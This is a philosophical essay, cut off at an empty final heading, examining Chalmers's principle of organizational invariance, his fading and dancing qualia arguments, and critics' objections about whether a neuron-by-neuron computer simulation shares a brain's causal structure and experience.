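# Organizational invariance and whether a digital simulation shares a brain's causal structure

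## What does the principle of organizational invariance say?

The philosopher David Chalmers formulated the principle of organizational invariance in the 1990s as a thesis about which physical systems have conscious experience. He holds that experience depends on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, and that the material of the parts matters only through its effect on that pattern. On this view, two systems with the same pattern, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon chips. Chalmers also argues that a computer running a suitable simulation of a brain would have the brain's pattern, and therefore its mind. This further claim is as controversial as the principle.

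Suppose an ordinary computer runs a model of one particular brain, neuron by neuron, and the model keeps matching what the brain would have done. The computer's memory holds numbers representing each neuron's current state. At each small time step, the program reads these numbers, calculates what every neuron should do next, and replaces the old numbers with new ones. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers describes such a machine and maintains that real causation occurs between the voltages in its circuits, in a pattern that precisely mirrors the causation between neurons. His critics see a processor that fetches and stores numbers, and they take the numbers for a running record of what a brain would do. Both sides can agree about the wiring, the program and every value in memory, but they disagree about whether the machine has the brain's causal organization or only holds a description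 of it.

### Causal topology and the changes that preserve it

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from Chalmers (2012), *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. A system's causal topology is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. For example, three lamps might be wired so that the third lights whenever the first two were both on a moment before. Three people raising and lowering flags by the same rule would have the same causal topology, and so would three neurons with the right connections.

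Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives a recipe for specifying such a pattern, which he there calls a functional organization. One lists the components, then the possible states of each component, and then the dependencies: how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all of them and on inputs from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on the states of the components. Nothing else goes into the specification. A physical system has the organization if one can divide it into that many parts, with that many states each, so that the real causal dependencies among the parts match the listed ones. (He also gives the recipe a formal version, an abstract machine called a combinatorial-state automaton.)

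The same object has many such organizations, because one can divide it coarsely or finely. At a very coarse level, a brain's two hemispheres probably form a system of two components, and many other things could share that organization. Chalmers therefore restricts the principle to a level fine enough to determine how the system behaves and would behave in other circumstances. In the brain, he takes this to be the level of neurons or possibly a coarser one. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise a man's sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, even though the twin does not share his experiences.

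An organizational invariant is a property that a system keeps through every change that preserves its causal topology. Chalmers lists five sorts of such change. The first two are moving the system and changing its shape or size. The third is replacing small parts with others that do the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The fourth is replacing the links between parts, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one, provided each part still depends on the others as it did before. The fifth is any other change that doesn't alter the pattern of interaction among the parts.

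The parts must be small because replacing a whole brain with a single box that behaves identically from the outside might destroy every interaction inside it. Chalmers allows that a giant lookup table, which only stores a response for every possible input, could behave like a person and have no mind. Replacing one neuron at a time avoids this problem because it preserves the interactions between neurons.

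It is less clear where the simulating computer fits. A memory location that holds a neuron's number does not do the neuron's job, because a processor does the work for all the neurons and also links them to each other. So the computer is not a plain case of swapping parts or links. If it shares the brain's topology, it probably does so under the general clause, which restates the definition and gives no independent test.

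Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its parts interact exactly as they did in the air. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, eventually nothing breaks food down or extracts energy from it, so digestion stops. A tube of toothpaste is no longer one if someone squeezes it into a sphere or fills it with peanut butter. Flying depends on height, digestion on chemistry, and being a tube of toothpaste on shape and contents. Causal topology includes none of these, so a claim that minds are different needs an argument.

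### Which mental properties are invariant

Part of the argument comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. This role consists of what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, the belief that it is raining is the state that typically arises from seeing rain and that, together with a wish to stay dry, makes a person reach for an umbrella. Functionalists usually conclude that minds are multiply realizable, because anything that can play the right causal role can realize a mental state. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes this point about consciousness, stating that the same organization could in principle exist in different physical substrates. Computational functionalists add that this organization is a computation.

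Chalmers accepts the functionalist account for only some of the mind. His 2012 paper divides mental properties into psychological ones, defined by their causal role, and phenomenal ones, defined by what it is like to have them. Belief, learning and perception, considered as things the mind does, are psychological, while the look of a red apple and the feel of a headache are phenomenal. Invariance follows almost immediately for psychological properties. The philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis had argued that a pattern of interaction among states defines these properties, and systems with the same causal topology share that pattern.

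Phenomenal properties are a harder case for Chalmers. Feeling pain does not seem to be the same as being in a state with a certain causal role, and he thinks the feeling probably can't be defined that way. He argues for its invariance separately, with thought experiments in which chips replace neurons a few at a time. The principle depends entirely on those arguments, because someone who rejects them can still accept that a silicon copy of a person would learn, remember and hold beliefs.

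The principle excludes properties that depend partly on the outside world. Suppose an animal knows that there is water over the next hill, and someone moves it, with its brain unchanged, to a place with no water over the next hill. Its causal topology is the same, but it no longer knows this, because nothing can know what is false. Belief may also be an exception, on accounts in which a belief's content depends on the believer's surroundings. These exceptions weaken the principle little, because causal topology still fixes everything the brain itself contributes to knowledge and belief, and a brain depends on its environment for the rest just as much as a computer would.

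### A law of nature

Chalmers distinguishes the strength of the laws connecting the physical world with experience from their shape. Their strength depends on whether the connection is necessary, so that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical process, or contingent, like the law of gravity. Their shape depends on which physical properties they involve: biochemical ones, quantum-mechanical ones, or organization. The principle of organizational invariance is a claim about shape. It implies that a system with a conscious person's organization but no experience, or different experience, would violate the laws of nature, though it may still be logically possible.

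Chalmers can hold the principle and still be a dualist because he takes organization to give rise to experience by natural law. In *The Conscious Mind* he bases his view on naturalistic dualism, which holds that experience is a feature of the world in its own right and that psychophysical laws tie it to physical systems. The principle constrains what those laws can be. He calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism, since organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural necessity, but experience need not consist in organization. A physicalist can also accept the principle and add that the connection is metaphysically necessary.

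The principle is a claim about the actual laws of nature, so it isn't refuted by our ability to imagine a robot that is organized like a human being and feels nothing. Many people take this as evidence against the principle, but it shows at most that such a robot is logically possible. Chalmers compares the inference to refuting Einstein by pointing out that a world without relativity is intelligible. The principle also doesn't imply that a silicon machine could be conscious. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it is consistent with there being no possible conscious systems, under the actual laws of nature, except those composed of neurons, glia and the like. The laws might allow only those materials to have the organization consciousness requires, in which case the principle would be true but would never apply to a silicon machine.

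### The simulated hurricane

Critics of artificial intelligence often object that it is odd to expect a real mind from a simulation of one, since a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet and simulated digestion makes no food disappear. Chalmers associates this objection with the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert gives a paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth as a recent example. He replies that the analogy is a fair warning against equating a simulation with its target, but is not an argument against conscious AI.

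According to Chalmers, a simulated X is a real X exactly when being an X is an organizational invariant. Being a hurricane is not, because it depends partly on velocity, shape and physical composition. If a large set of billiard balls slowly went through the same pattern of interactions as a hurricane, the result would not be a hurricane. Heat is not an organizational invariant either, for similar reasons. Other properties are. For example, he says that a simulation of a system containing a causal loop itself contains a causal loop. If experience is also an organizational invariant, the right sort of simulation will have it.

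The rule does answer the quick form of the objection. Wetness, heat and digestion all depend on particular materials or motions, but adding more examples like these cannot show that experience does too. Kanai and Ma similarly conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name the relevant structure it lacks. They also note that a simulation need not duplicate a brain's biological material to have its organization. But the rule gives no reason to think that experience does or doesn't depend on particular materials or motions, so that reason has to come from the arguments for invariance.

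In the 2012 paper, Chalmers writes that a simulation will share the topology of the modelled system "if appropriately designed". A program that predicted only the signals a brain sends to its muscles would simulate something about the brain, but it would not meet this condition because nothing in it need correspond to individual neurons. The neuron-by-neuron program has at least an entry for each neuron. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers treats these entries, together with the causation among the circuits, as enough, and much of the later criticism is about whether they are.

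### Two premises

His case for the simulated mind therefore has two premises:

1. Mental properties, apart from whatever the environment contributes, are organizational invariants.
2. A suitable computer simulation of a brain has the brain's fine-grained causal topology.

If both premises are true, the simulation has every mental property that depends only on the brain itself. The premises are independent, so people who reject the conclusion may reject different premises.

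Someone may grant that the machine has the brain's organization but deny that this is enough for consciousness. People who think consciousness needs the right biochemistry take this position. So, in effect, does anyone persuaded by the philosopher Ned Block's example, which Chalmers discusses, in which the population of China reproduces the full causal pattern of a brain and the idea of a group mind is meant to seem absurd. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, leaves room for a broader version he calls "dynamism", on which some physical, non-computational properties may be essential to cognition, though not necessarily those of neurons.

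One can also accept the first premise and deny the second. A functionalist might think that a network of artificial neurons, each a separate device with its own connections, would be conscious, but that an ordinary computer running a model of the network would not be, because the computer's parts do not affect one another in the right pattern. Chalmers makes clear that the principle would still hold if the second premise were false. In response to the worry that silicon might be unable to do even what a single neuron does, he says that no silicon system would then have the brain's organization, so the principle would imply nothing about silicon.

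Harnad also attacks the second premise. He grants that a computer simulating the solar system has a causal structure, but calls it "the *wrong* causal structure". It is the structure of hardware executing an algorithm, and nothing in it orbits or exerts gravitational attraction. The program mirrors the planets only formally, in the sense that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. He compares it to the equation of a circle, which describes the shape exactly but is not round.

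The point about the planets is the weaker part of this objection. If "causal structure" includes the kind of force at work, Harnad is obviously right, but Chalmers can agree, because causal topology leaves out how the links work and so gravitational attraction is not an organizational invariant. Harnad's remark about interpretation is harder to answer. If the computer corresponds to the solar system only for someone who reads the symbols in a certain way, then it does not have the solar system's topology either, and a computer simulating a brain would not have the brain's.

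We can examine that charge without a theory of consciousness by using Chalmers's own example of a causal loop. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and a computer simulates the pair. Having such a loop is by definition a matter of causal topology, so the first premise is not in dispute here. Whether the computer contains the loop depends entirely on what causes what inside the machine when a processor updates the two stored numbers that represent the neurons.

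## Why think experience depends only on causal organization?

Unlike a causal loop, the feeling of a headache is not by definition part of a system's causal topology, so Chalmers needs an argument for his first premise, that experience is an organizational invariant. His 1995 paper gives two, and in both, silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of experts, 66 respondents gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems could in principle have experiences, and the reasons they offered still included gradual replacement.

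Some philosophers have the intuition that Block's population of China, or a system of water pipes, would feel nothing even if it had a brain's organization. This would be a case of absent qualia, where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Others grant that a silicon copy of a person might have experiences but suspect that it might see blue where the person sees red, which would be a case of inverted qualia. Chalmers answers that it is just as odd that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, and they do, so oddness is weak evidence. To break the stand-off, he assumes that the copy's experience is missing or different and derives a consequence that he thinks is very hard to believe. He offers these arguments as reasons to find his view plausible, since he thinks proof is generally not available in this area.

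### Fading qualia

Suppose that a silicon system, which Chalmers calls Robot, has exactly the organization of a conscious person but no experience. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny sensors pick up the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron, the chip computes a response, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical outputs.
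2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron and joins the two chips by an ordinary digital connection, so that chemistry remains only where chips meet neurons. The silicon region grows until no neurons are left. If the brain's other cells, the glia, also matter to its processing, the surgeon replaces those too.
3. The organization stays the same throughout, and so does everything the person says and does. But the person was conscious at the start and the final system, which is a copy of Robot, is not. Experience must have gone somewhere along the way.
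4. It might go all at once. In that case swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers finds no such jump in any known fundamental law. Small causes can have large effects in a chaotic system, but the dependence there is still continuous, so there are always cases in between.
5. Otherwise it fades. Then some intermediate subject, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has dim experiences. Joe is at a basketball game and exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, which to him is a distant rumble.
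6. Joe reasons as well as the original person did, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers considers this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it. Joe's experience has not faded, and Robot is conscious.

People often state the argument in a simpler and weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: one chip makes a negligible difference to consciousness, so a brain full of chips must be conscious too. The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain from a heap makes a negligible difference. Chalmers instead allows that experience might diminish a little with each chip, and he objects to what the subjects partway through the replacement would have to be like.

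That objection assumes two things. The first is that Joe's judgements depend on his organization, so that he really judges that he is seeing bright red and is not just saying the words. The second is that a rational, conscious being whose mind is working properly can judge its own experiences at least roughly correctly.

Searle described a case that conflicts with the first assumption. The patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." His beliefs are true but no longer control his behaviour. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for these beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the patient was enjoying the game, and it would be strange to attribute his horror to the chips. If Searle were right, a belief could change from "Nice basketball game" to something like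 despair with no change anywhere in the processing. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what a brain is doing.

The second assumption has apparent counterexamples. One is falling asleep, when experience fades, but the ability to tell colours apart or answer questions fades too, and a drowsy person doesn't usually judge himself wide awake. A closer case is blindness denial, in which people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these people's ways of forming beliefs are damaged, whereas Joe's work as well as anyone's. This limits the assumption to unimpaired minds, which Joe's is by every functional test. An opponent may still say that losing neurons has cut Joe off from his own experience in a way no such test could detect.

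### Dancing qualia

The first argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If Joe's reds were slowly turning blue, he would still see a difference wherever he claimed to see one, and his vivid experiences would still be vivid, so he would not be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers needs a second argument for this case:

1. Suppose that a person and a silicon copy with the same organization are both looking at an apple, and that the person experiences red while the copy experiences blue.
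2. Build a series of systems between them, replacing a tenth of the brain each time. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so some pair of neighbours must have noticeably different experiences. Call one of them the person and the other Bill. They differ in at most a tenth of their parts, where the person has a neural circuit and Bill has a silicon one.
3. Install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the person's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs and stay in step, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain.
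4. Flip the switch. The person is now physically like Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, and so must see a blue apple.
5. The silicon circuit does just what the neural one would have done, so the person carries on as if nobody had touched the switch. Someone could flip it back and forth, making red and blue "dance" before the person's eyes, and there would be no exclamation and no shift of attention.
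6. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that experience could change so much, under full attention, without the person being able to notice. The two systems must therefore have had the same experience all along.

The argument also works against absent qualia, with vivid and faint experiences in place of red and blue. It assumes that a rational, attentive person can notice a large change in experience, and it depends on what counts as noticing. In the short version in his 2012 paper, Chalmers says that noticing should be defined functionally, in which case a switch that preserves the organization cannot cause any noticing. Under a different definition, he says, the noticing would be "a thin event indeed", because it could not alter the system's processing or lead the system to mention it.

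Chalmers admits that his argument has several gaps. It does not rule out very slight inversions, such as between two neighbouring shades of dark red, or changes at the unattended edge of vision. It leaves open whether a person's distant past could directly affect present experience. It also requires the two circuits to run at the same speed, so covering a much slower copy would require repeating the experiment on a slowed-down brain. He regards a theory built on any of these gaps as arbitrary. For most of them this is fair, since, for example, few people who doubt that silicon could feel would accept that it feels only when it runs at the right speed.

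### Do the arguments beg the question?

Block thinks that arguments from replacing neurons with chips beg the question. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) explains that even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it would not follow that felt experience had stayed the same, because that is what is in dispute. Block accepts for the sake of argument that chips could do everything neurons do, although Godfrey-Smith doubts that any replacement could be exact. According to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to *Blockheads!* (2019), Block thinks that something about our biology, perhaps its "electrochemical character", is probably essential to experience.

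Chalmers's argument is not plainly circular, because it relies on the premise that rational conscious beings can judge their experiences roughly correctly. This premise is not about silicon, and a person could accept it before forming any opinion about Robot. The charge of circularity would be decisive if Chalmers had argued directly from the same behaviour to the same experience.

It is less clear that the premise extends to Joe, because all the evidence for it comes from creatures with brains made of neurons. Someone with Block's view can say that the same cells produce both our experiences and our judgements about them, and that this is why the two agree. If chips replaced those cells but took over only the work of judging, the judgements would remain while the experience faded. On this theory we should expect Joe's mistakes, and our ordinary accuracy is no evidence against them. Chalmers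 can reply that the theory makes experience depend on something that has no influence on what anyone thinks about their experience. That counts against the theory, but someone already confident that biology matters may accept it.

Block also has his own reasons for separating experience from judgement. Pautz and Stoljar describe his use of GK, a brain-injured patient who could identify a single object on either side but, when there were objects on both sides, claimed not to see the one on the left. In brain scans by the neuroscientist Geraint Rees, a region that responds to faces was almost as active when GK denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one. Block takes seriously the possibility that GK had an experience of a face that he couldn't know about. Chalmers could put GK in the same class as people with blindness denial, since both have brain damage. He couldn't give the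 same answer to Block's further claim that healthy people looking at a complex scene are conscious of more than they can report or think about. Still, being unable to report a detail in a crowded scene is a much smaller failure than Joe's mistake about the uniforms he is watching.

Chalmers also challenges the biological view by pointing out that the molecules in a brain change constantly. If experience depended on more than organization, he argues, our own qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing. He says the functional level is the only principled place to draw a line between changes that affect experience and changes that don't. Block's suggestion seems to provide another place. A neuron remains an electrochemical device as its molecules are replaced, whereas a silicon chip is not one, so ordinary turnover need not disturb experience even if replacing neurons with chips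 would.

### Could feeling be like heat?

Harnad objects to the dancing qualia argument on different grounds. He leaves room for dynamism, the view that feeling may depend on the physical process itself, as heat and motion do. Switching between his real planets and the computer that models them would turn motion on and off, and anybody could see the difference. If feeling is like motion, the switch in Chalmers's experiment might turn feeling on and off too. But only the subject can observe its own feeling, and the experiment's design forces it to behave identically in both settings. It would therefore say that it was feeling something even when it was not.

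Harnad is right about what the experiment could show. Chalmers imagines actually installing a switch in his own head and predicts that he would report a constant shade of red. He says this would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously. But the design guarantees the same report whether or not his experience changes. An observation that has probability 1 under both hypotheses should not change the odds between them, so the report is no evidence for the principle. The argument depends entirely on the premise that a subject could notice such a change.

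Harnad's example of a switch between feeling and no feeling does not refute that premise. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience at all might wrongly claim to have some, because there would be nobody there to be mistaken. His difficulty is with the cases between full feeling and none. If a switch that replaces a tenth of the brain abolishes feeling, one can instead replace that tenth a few neurons at a time. Feeling must then either vanish at a single step or pass through faded stages like Joe's.

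Harnad suggests that the subject might notice the change but be unable to do anything about it. This sounds like Searle's trapped patient, and Chalmers's reply to Searle applies if noticing involves forming a belief. Harnad denies that noticing has to be functional, since it feels like something to notice. The subject would then have a feeling of noticing that led to no thought, memory or intention. Harnad can accept this more easily than most people, because he thinks that feeling seems to be causally superfluous in any explanation of what we can do. But his comparison with heat fails here, because a furnace's heat affects the things around it, so we would soon detect a replacement part that gave off no heat.

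Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, questions the premise without assuming that experience has no effects. He argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are identical before and after the switch, it is not at all absurd that introspection would fail to detect a real difference in experience. Introspection, on this view, is like any other process in that it can respond only to the signals it receives. The same point applies to Joe, whose introspection also works on unchanged signals. Chalmers never claimed that such a failure was contradictory, so Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't refute him outright, but it makes the failure seem less bizarre than Chalmers suggests.

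### A change of experience and an experience of change

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998), van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima agree with Chalmers that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before someone's eyes unnoticed, but they deny that his thought experiment produces this situation. They call the system with the neural circuit CarboBob and the one with the silicon circuit SiliBob. When the switch flips, a red experience in CarboBob gives way to a blue one in SiliBob, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change. Similarly, two people taking turns at a telescope may have different visual experiences without either of them experiencing a change.

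They give two main reasons for thinking that SiliBob would feel no change:

- Remembering a sight uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. If those mechanisms are in the visual cortex that the switch replaces, SiliBob not only sees a blue apple but remembers it as having been blue a moment ago. He compares the two and finds no difference.
- Suppose the switch instantly destroyed the whole brain and put a silicon copy in its place. The new brain would be in exactly the same state if the old one had never existed, so nothing in it could register a change from the old one.

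Chalmers's 1995 paper contains an answer to the second reason. He limits the difference between the two systems to about a tenth of the brain because, if the switch replaced half, one might reasonably say that it created a new person, who would have no change to notice. Swapping the whole brain far exceeds that limit. Van Heuveln and colleagues respond that one can identify an individual either by physical makeup or by organization, and that choosing between these begs the question. But when nine-tenths of the brain stays in place, both criteria seem to identify the same person throughout, because most of the matter and all of the organization stay the same.

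The point about memory is harder to answer because it applies even if there is only one person. That person sees blue, correctly judges that the apple looks the way he remembers it, and is wrong only about what he experienced a moment earlier. It would be strange if flipping a switch changed the felt quality of his memories. Still, misremembering an experience is a milder failure than missing an obvious change.

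The same objection does not work against the fading qualia argument. Joe claims to see many shades of red side by side when his experience contains far fewer, so he is wrong about his present experience whatever he remembers. The fading argument is therefore probably the better of the two, although it establishes less, because it cannot rule out inverted qualia. Chalmers, however, judged the dancing argument more convincing in his 1995 paper.

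A committed opponent can resist both arguments. But both show that anyone who denies the principle must accept that people who function perfectly well could have experiences that don't match their judgements about them. This is a good reason to favour the principle if one has no strong prior view about biology.

### One chip for each neuron

In both arguments, each chip takes the place of a neuron. It receives signals from the same neighbours, works at the same time as all the other parts, and drives the next cells directly. Chalmers can therefore assume that the organization survives, because every part and link has an obvious counterpart that can be found without a theory of computation. If the arguments succeed, they show that a brain of separate chips, wired together as the neurons were, would have the same experiences as the original person.

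The ordinary computer in the second premise has a single processor that updates the stored numbers for each neuron in turn, whereas the chips all act together. The arguments as Chalmers first states them therefore don't yet cover a single processor updating a table. He then imagines tiny workers who replace the neurons and gradually double up on their tasks, until one worker does everything with the help of written records. But he extends his conclusion to that worker only if the original causal organization remains.

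## How finely must two systems match?

Every replacement for a neuron leaves something out. A silicon chip has no cell membrane, burns no glucose and probably responds a fraction of a millisecond early or late. A worker who replaces a neuron using written records leaves out far more. A replacement preserves the original organization only if the details it changes aren't part of it, so Chalmers has to specify how much detail "fine-grained" organization includes.

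### Fine enough to determine behaviour

Chalmers requires a level "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". The word "causation" excludes a lookup table, which produces the right behaviour through the wrong causal process. Pelczar, by contrast, argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a whole brain has the same mental properties, whatever happens in between, so even a lookup table could have a mind.

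Most critics think the level of neurons, Chalmers's likely choice, may be too coarse. His criterion doesn't settle the matter, partly because the level it requires depends on how precisely one describes behaviour. A model might predict a person's next word without predicting the millisecond at which the lips part. The criterion also sets only a minimum level of detail. If the states of neurons determine behaviour, so do the states of the molecules in them. Choosing neurons over molecules therefore requires a further rule that the coarsest sufficient level counts.

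It may also be that no level of description much above the molecules is sufficient. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, explains this in terms of causal closure. A coarse level of description is causally closed if setting its variables determines what happens next at that level as fully as adding finer detail would. Engineers design computers to have this property, which is why programmers can ignore voltages. Brains faced no evolutionary pressure to have it, and Seth thinks it may be partly or wholly absent in them. Researchers have developed measures of closure, so whether brains have it is at least partly an empirical question.

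A simulation also has to be simple enough to run. According to the forum post *Is the mind a program?*, a classical computer on Earth could simulate a brain only at a level well above atoms, molecules and biophysics. A model that includes only the firing of neurons is much easier to run. But if the concentration of some chemical affects which neurons fire next, current firing alone does not determine what fires a moment later, and the model is too coarse by Chalmers's standard.

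### Similarity by degrees

Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in different hardware makes sense. Timing is his simplest example. Some facts about timing clearly matter to how a brain works, such as how long a process takes and whether two processes coincide. Others look unimportant, but a process that takes a millisecond longer is still a different process. He thinks functionalists have tended to ignore this because they had programs in mind, and Microsoft Word is the same program on a fast machine and a slow one. He thinks it is ill-posed to ask how accurate the timing of a "perfect" duplicate must be, because two systems are only ever functionally similar to some degree. Likewise, he says that if the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is different too, though only slightly.

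How closely a replacement must match a neuron's timing depends on what the rest of the circuit does with the signal. Suppose a neuron fires only when signals from two others reach it within a millisecond of each other. If a chip replaces one of those two and responds two milliseconds late, the receiving neuron doesn't fire, and everything that depends on its firing changes. If the receiving neuron instead adds up signals over a tenth of a second, the same delay makes almost no difference.

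Godfrey-Smith concludes that the replacement arguments fail. He expects small differences to accumulate inside the brain and in its behaviour as chips replace neurons. People change over the years anyway, so he compares two histories, one in which a person keeps their neurons and one in which a surgeon replaces them. If these histories diverge, there is no reason to believe that experience stays the same. An outside observer with good enough instruments could also detect a difference when the switch is flipped in the dancing qualia experiment, whether or not the subject notices.

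This defeats the arguments as Chalmers states them, because both assume that the organization stays exactly the same. It less clearly defeats a weaker version. Suppose that Joe, the subject partway through the replacement, speaks a few milliseconds later than he would have with all his neurons. If his experience has faded, he is still badly wrong about it, and such a small difference in timing doesn't explain such a large mistake. The arguments could then support the graded principle that systems with similar organization have correspondingly similar mental properties. Pelczar includes this principle in his definition of mainstream functionalism. To resist this version, Godfrey-Smith needs the differences to grow until Joe no longer functions much like the original person. We can't learn from the thought experiment whether they would, because that depends on facts about neurons and chips.

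### Which materials could do a neuron's job?

Godfrey-Smith credits much of his thinking here to the philosopher Rosa Cao. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it. Almost any solid object can serve as a paperweight, but few can serve as a lens, and the more exactly one specifies the lens, the fewer materials will do. She points out that this is compatible with organizational invariance. Unlike Block, she thinks biology matters because it performs functions that other materials can't.

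A neuron's activity changes the neuron itself, and Cao counts these internal changes among its outputs because they affect how it will respond later. A neuron may therefore be harder to replace than if it only turned electrical inputs into electrical outputs. She adds that the working unit may sometimes be a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. Because of how brains evolved, the processes that keep their cells alive are also closely connected to those that carry information. Seth repeats her example of nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He also cites Chintaluri and Vogels's finding that some spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

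The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has a similar doubt about Chalmers's chips. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her remark that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, she explains why spikes make such an equivalent look easier to build than it is. Many materials can carry a voltage, but a spike typically ends in the release of a chemical whose effects depend on the shapes of particular proteins.

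Chirimuuta also reports a reply by Drayson, who says that computation is the implementation of a formal system and so does not inherently depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta answers that scientists model the brain by leaving out details, and that having such a model doesn't show that the brain implements a formal system. She thinks that no description of the brain is both rich enough to account for its behaviour and feasible to run in a very different material. As evidence of the energy demands, she cites an estimate that a brain uses about 17 watts and a large computing cluster about 2 megawatts, over 100,000 times as much.

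These arguments work better against the surgeon's chips than against a computer that simulates a whole brain. A chip among living neurons has to absorb and release real nitric oxide. In a complete simulation, the gas is simulated too, so the program only has to calculate how its concentration changes and how it affects each cell. This might still take far more computing power than anyone has. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. But Chalmers can reply that the low-level laws of physics are, as far as we know, computable, so the obstacle is the amount of computing power required.

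But he needs the chips for his first premise, because the replacement arguments depend on them. If the laws of nature rule out such chips, Seth thinks imagining them can teach us little about the actual world. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron in every relevant respect. They conclude that humanlike consciousness may require something very like human neurons, but that this doesn't rule out other kinds of consciousness in other materials. That seems right, though it does little to help someone who wants a simulation to have the same experiences as a particular person.

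### Noise, continuity and chaos

Chalmers argues that a duplicate doesn't have to match a brain exactly. In a passage of *The Conscious Mind* that Godfrey-Smith discusses, Chalmers writes that, for our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Biological processes are noisy, so even if a neuron received the same input twice in the same state, random events in and around it would make its responses slightly different. Chalmers argues that a chip only needs to respond within the neuron's range of possible responses, because the neuron itself is no more precise than that.

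Chalmers's 2012 paper applies the same reasoning to continuous quantities. The abstract machines he uses to describe causal topology have discrete states and advance in steps, whereas voltages and concentrations vary smoothly. He says the states could take real-number values, and the steps could even be replaced with differential equations, which describe smooth change over time. But he considers this unnecessary, because a discrete model can approximate a continuous process as closely as one likes. Noise also prevents a physical system from carrying out a continuous computation with perfect reliability, so a brain could only approximate one too.

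Chaos seems to be a problem for this reply, because in a chaotic system a minute error grows until it changes the outcome. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a mind's proper functioning depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, since noise would wash out such precision. A simulation might choose tea when the person chose coffee, but the person might have chosen tea too if the noise had been slightly different. So at best, we should expect a neuron-by-neuron model of a particular brain to keep doing things that the brain might have done, even if they differ from what it actually does.

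A duplicate has to match the probabilities of a neuron's various responses, as well as stay within their range on each occasion. Suppose that each of 100 neurons in a chain passes on a signal after a delay that varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. Random variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation for the whole chain is 0.2 × √100, or 2 milliseconds. Now replace each neuron with a chip that is always 0.2 milliseconds slower than the neuron's average. Every chip is well within its neuron's range, but the chain is 20 milliseconds late. This is ten standard deviations from the average, a delay the original chain would practically never produce. Chalmers can accept this requirement, because he allows for probabilistic machines as well as deterministic ones.

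Godfrey-Smith also objects that neurons change through their normal activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so the rules a brain follows are always changing. These changes and the effects of noise compound over time, and comparing a neuron with a chip on a single occasion misses this. He doesn't accept noise as a reason to lower the standard for duplicates, and considers it one more functional difference between living and artificial systems.

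In principle, a model can handle changing rules. If a connection grows stronger with use, the model can include its strength as another variable, with a fixed rule for how use alters it. Strengthening the connection then changes the model's state rather than its rules. Compounding errors are a more serious problem, because a small error in the rule for learning could affect every later response. But two exact copies of a living brain would also diverge if they had different noise, so the fair comparison is between all the histories the duplicate might have and all those the brain might have had.

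Not all small differences grow. Cao quotes an earlier article in which Chirimuuta observes that organisms maintain their functions despite constant disturbance, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while everything inside it moves. If a duplicate corrected itself in similar ways, many errors might disappear before they accumulated. Godfrey-Smith's prediction that errors would accumulate is plausible for crude chips, but he doesn't estimate how fast they would do so in good ones.

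### Rhythms, fields and metabolism

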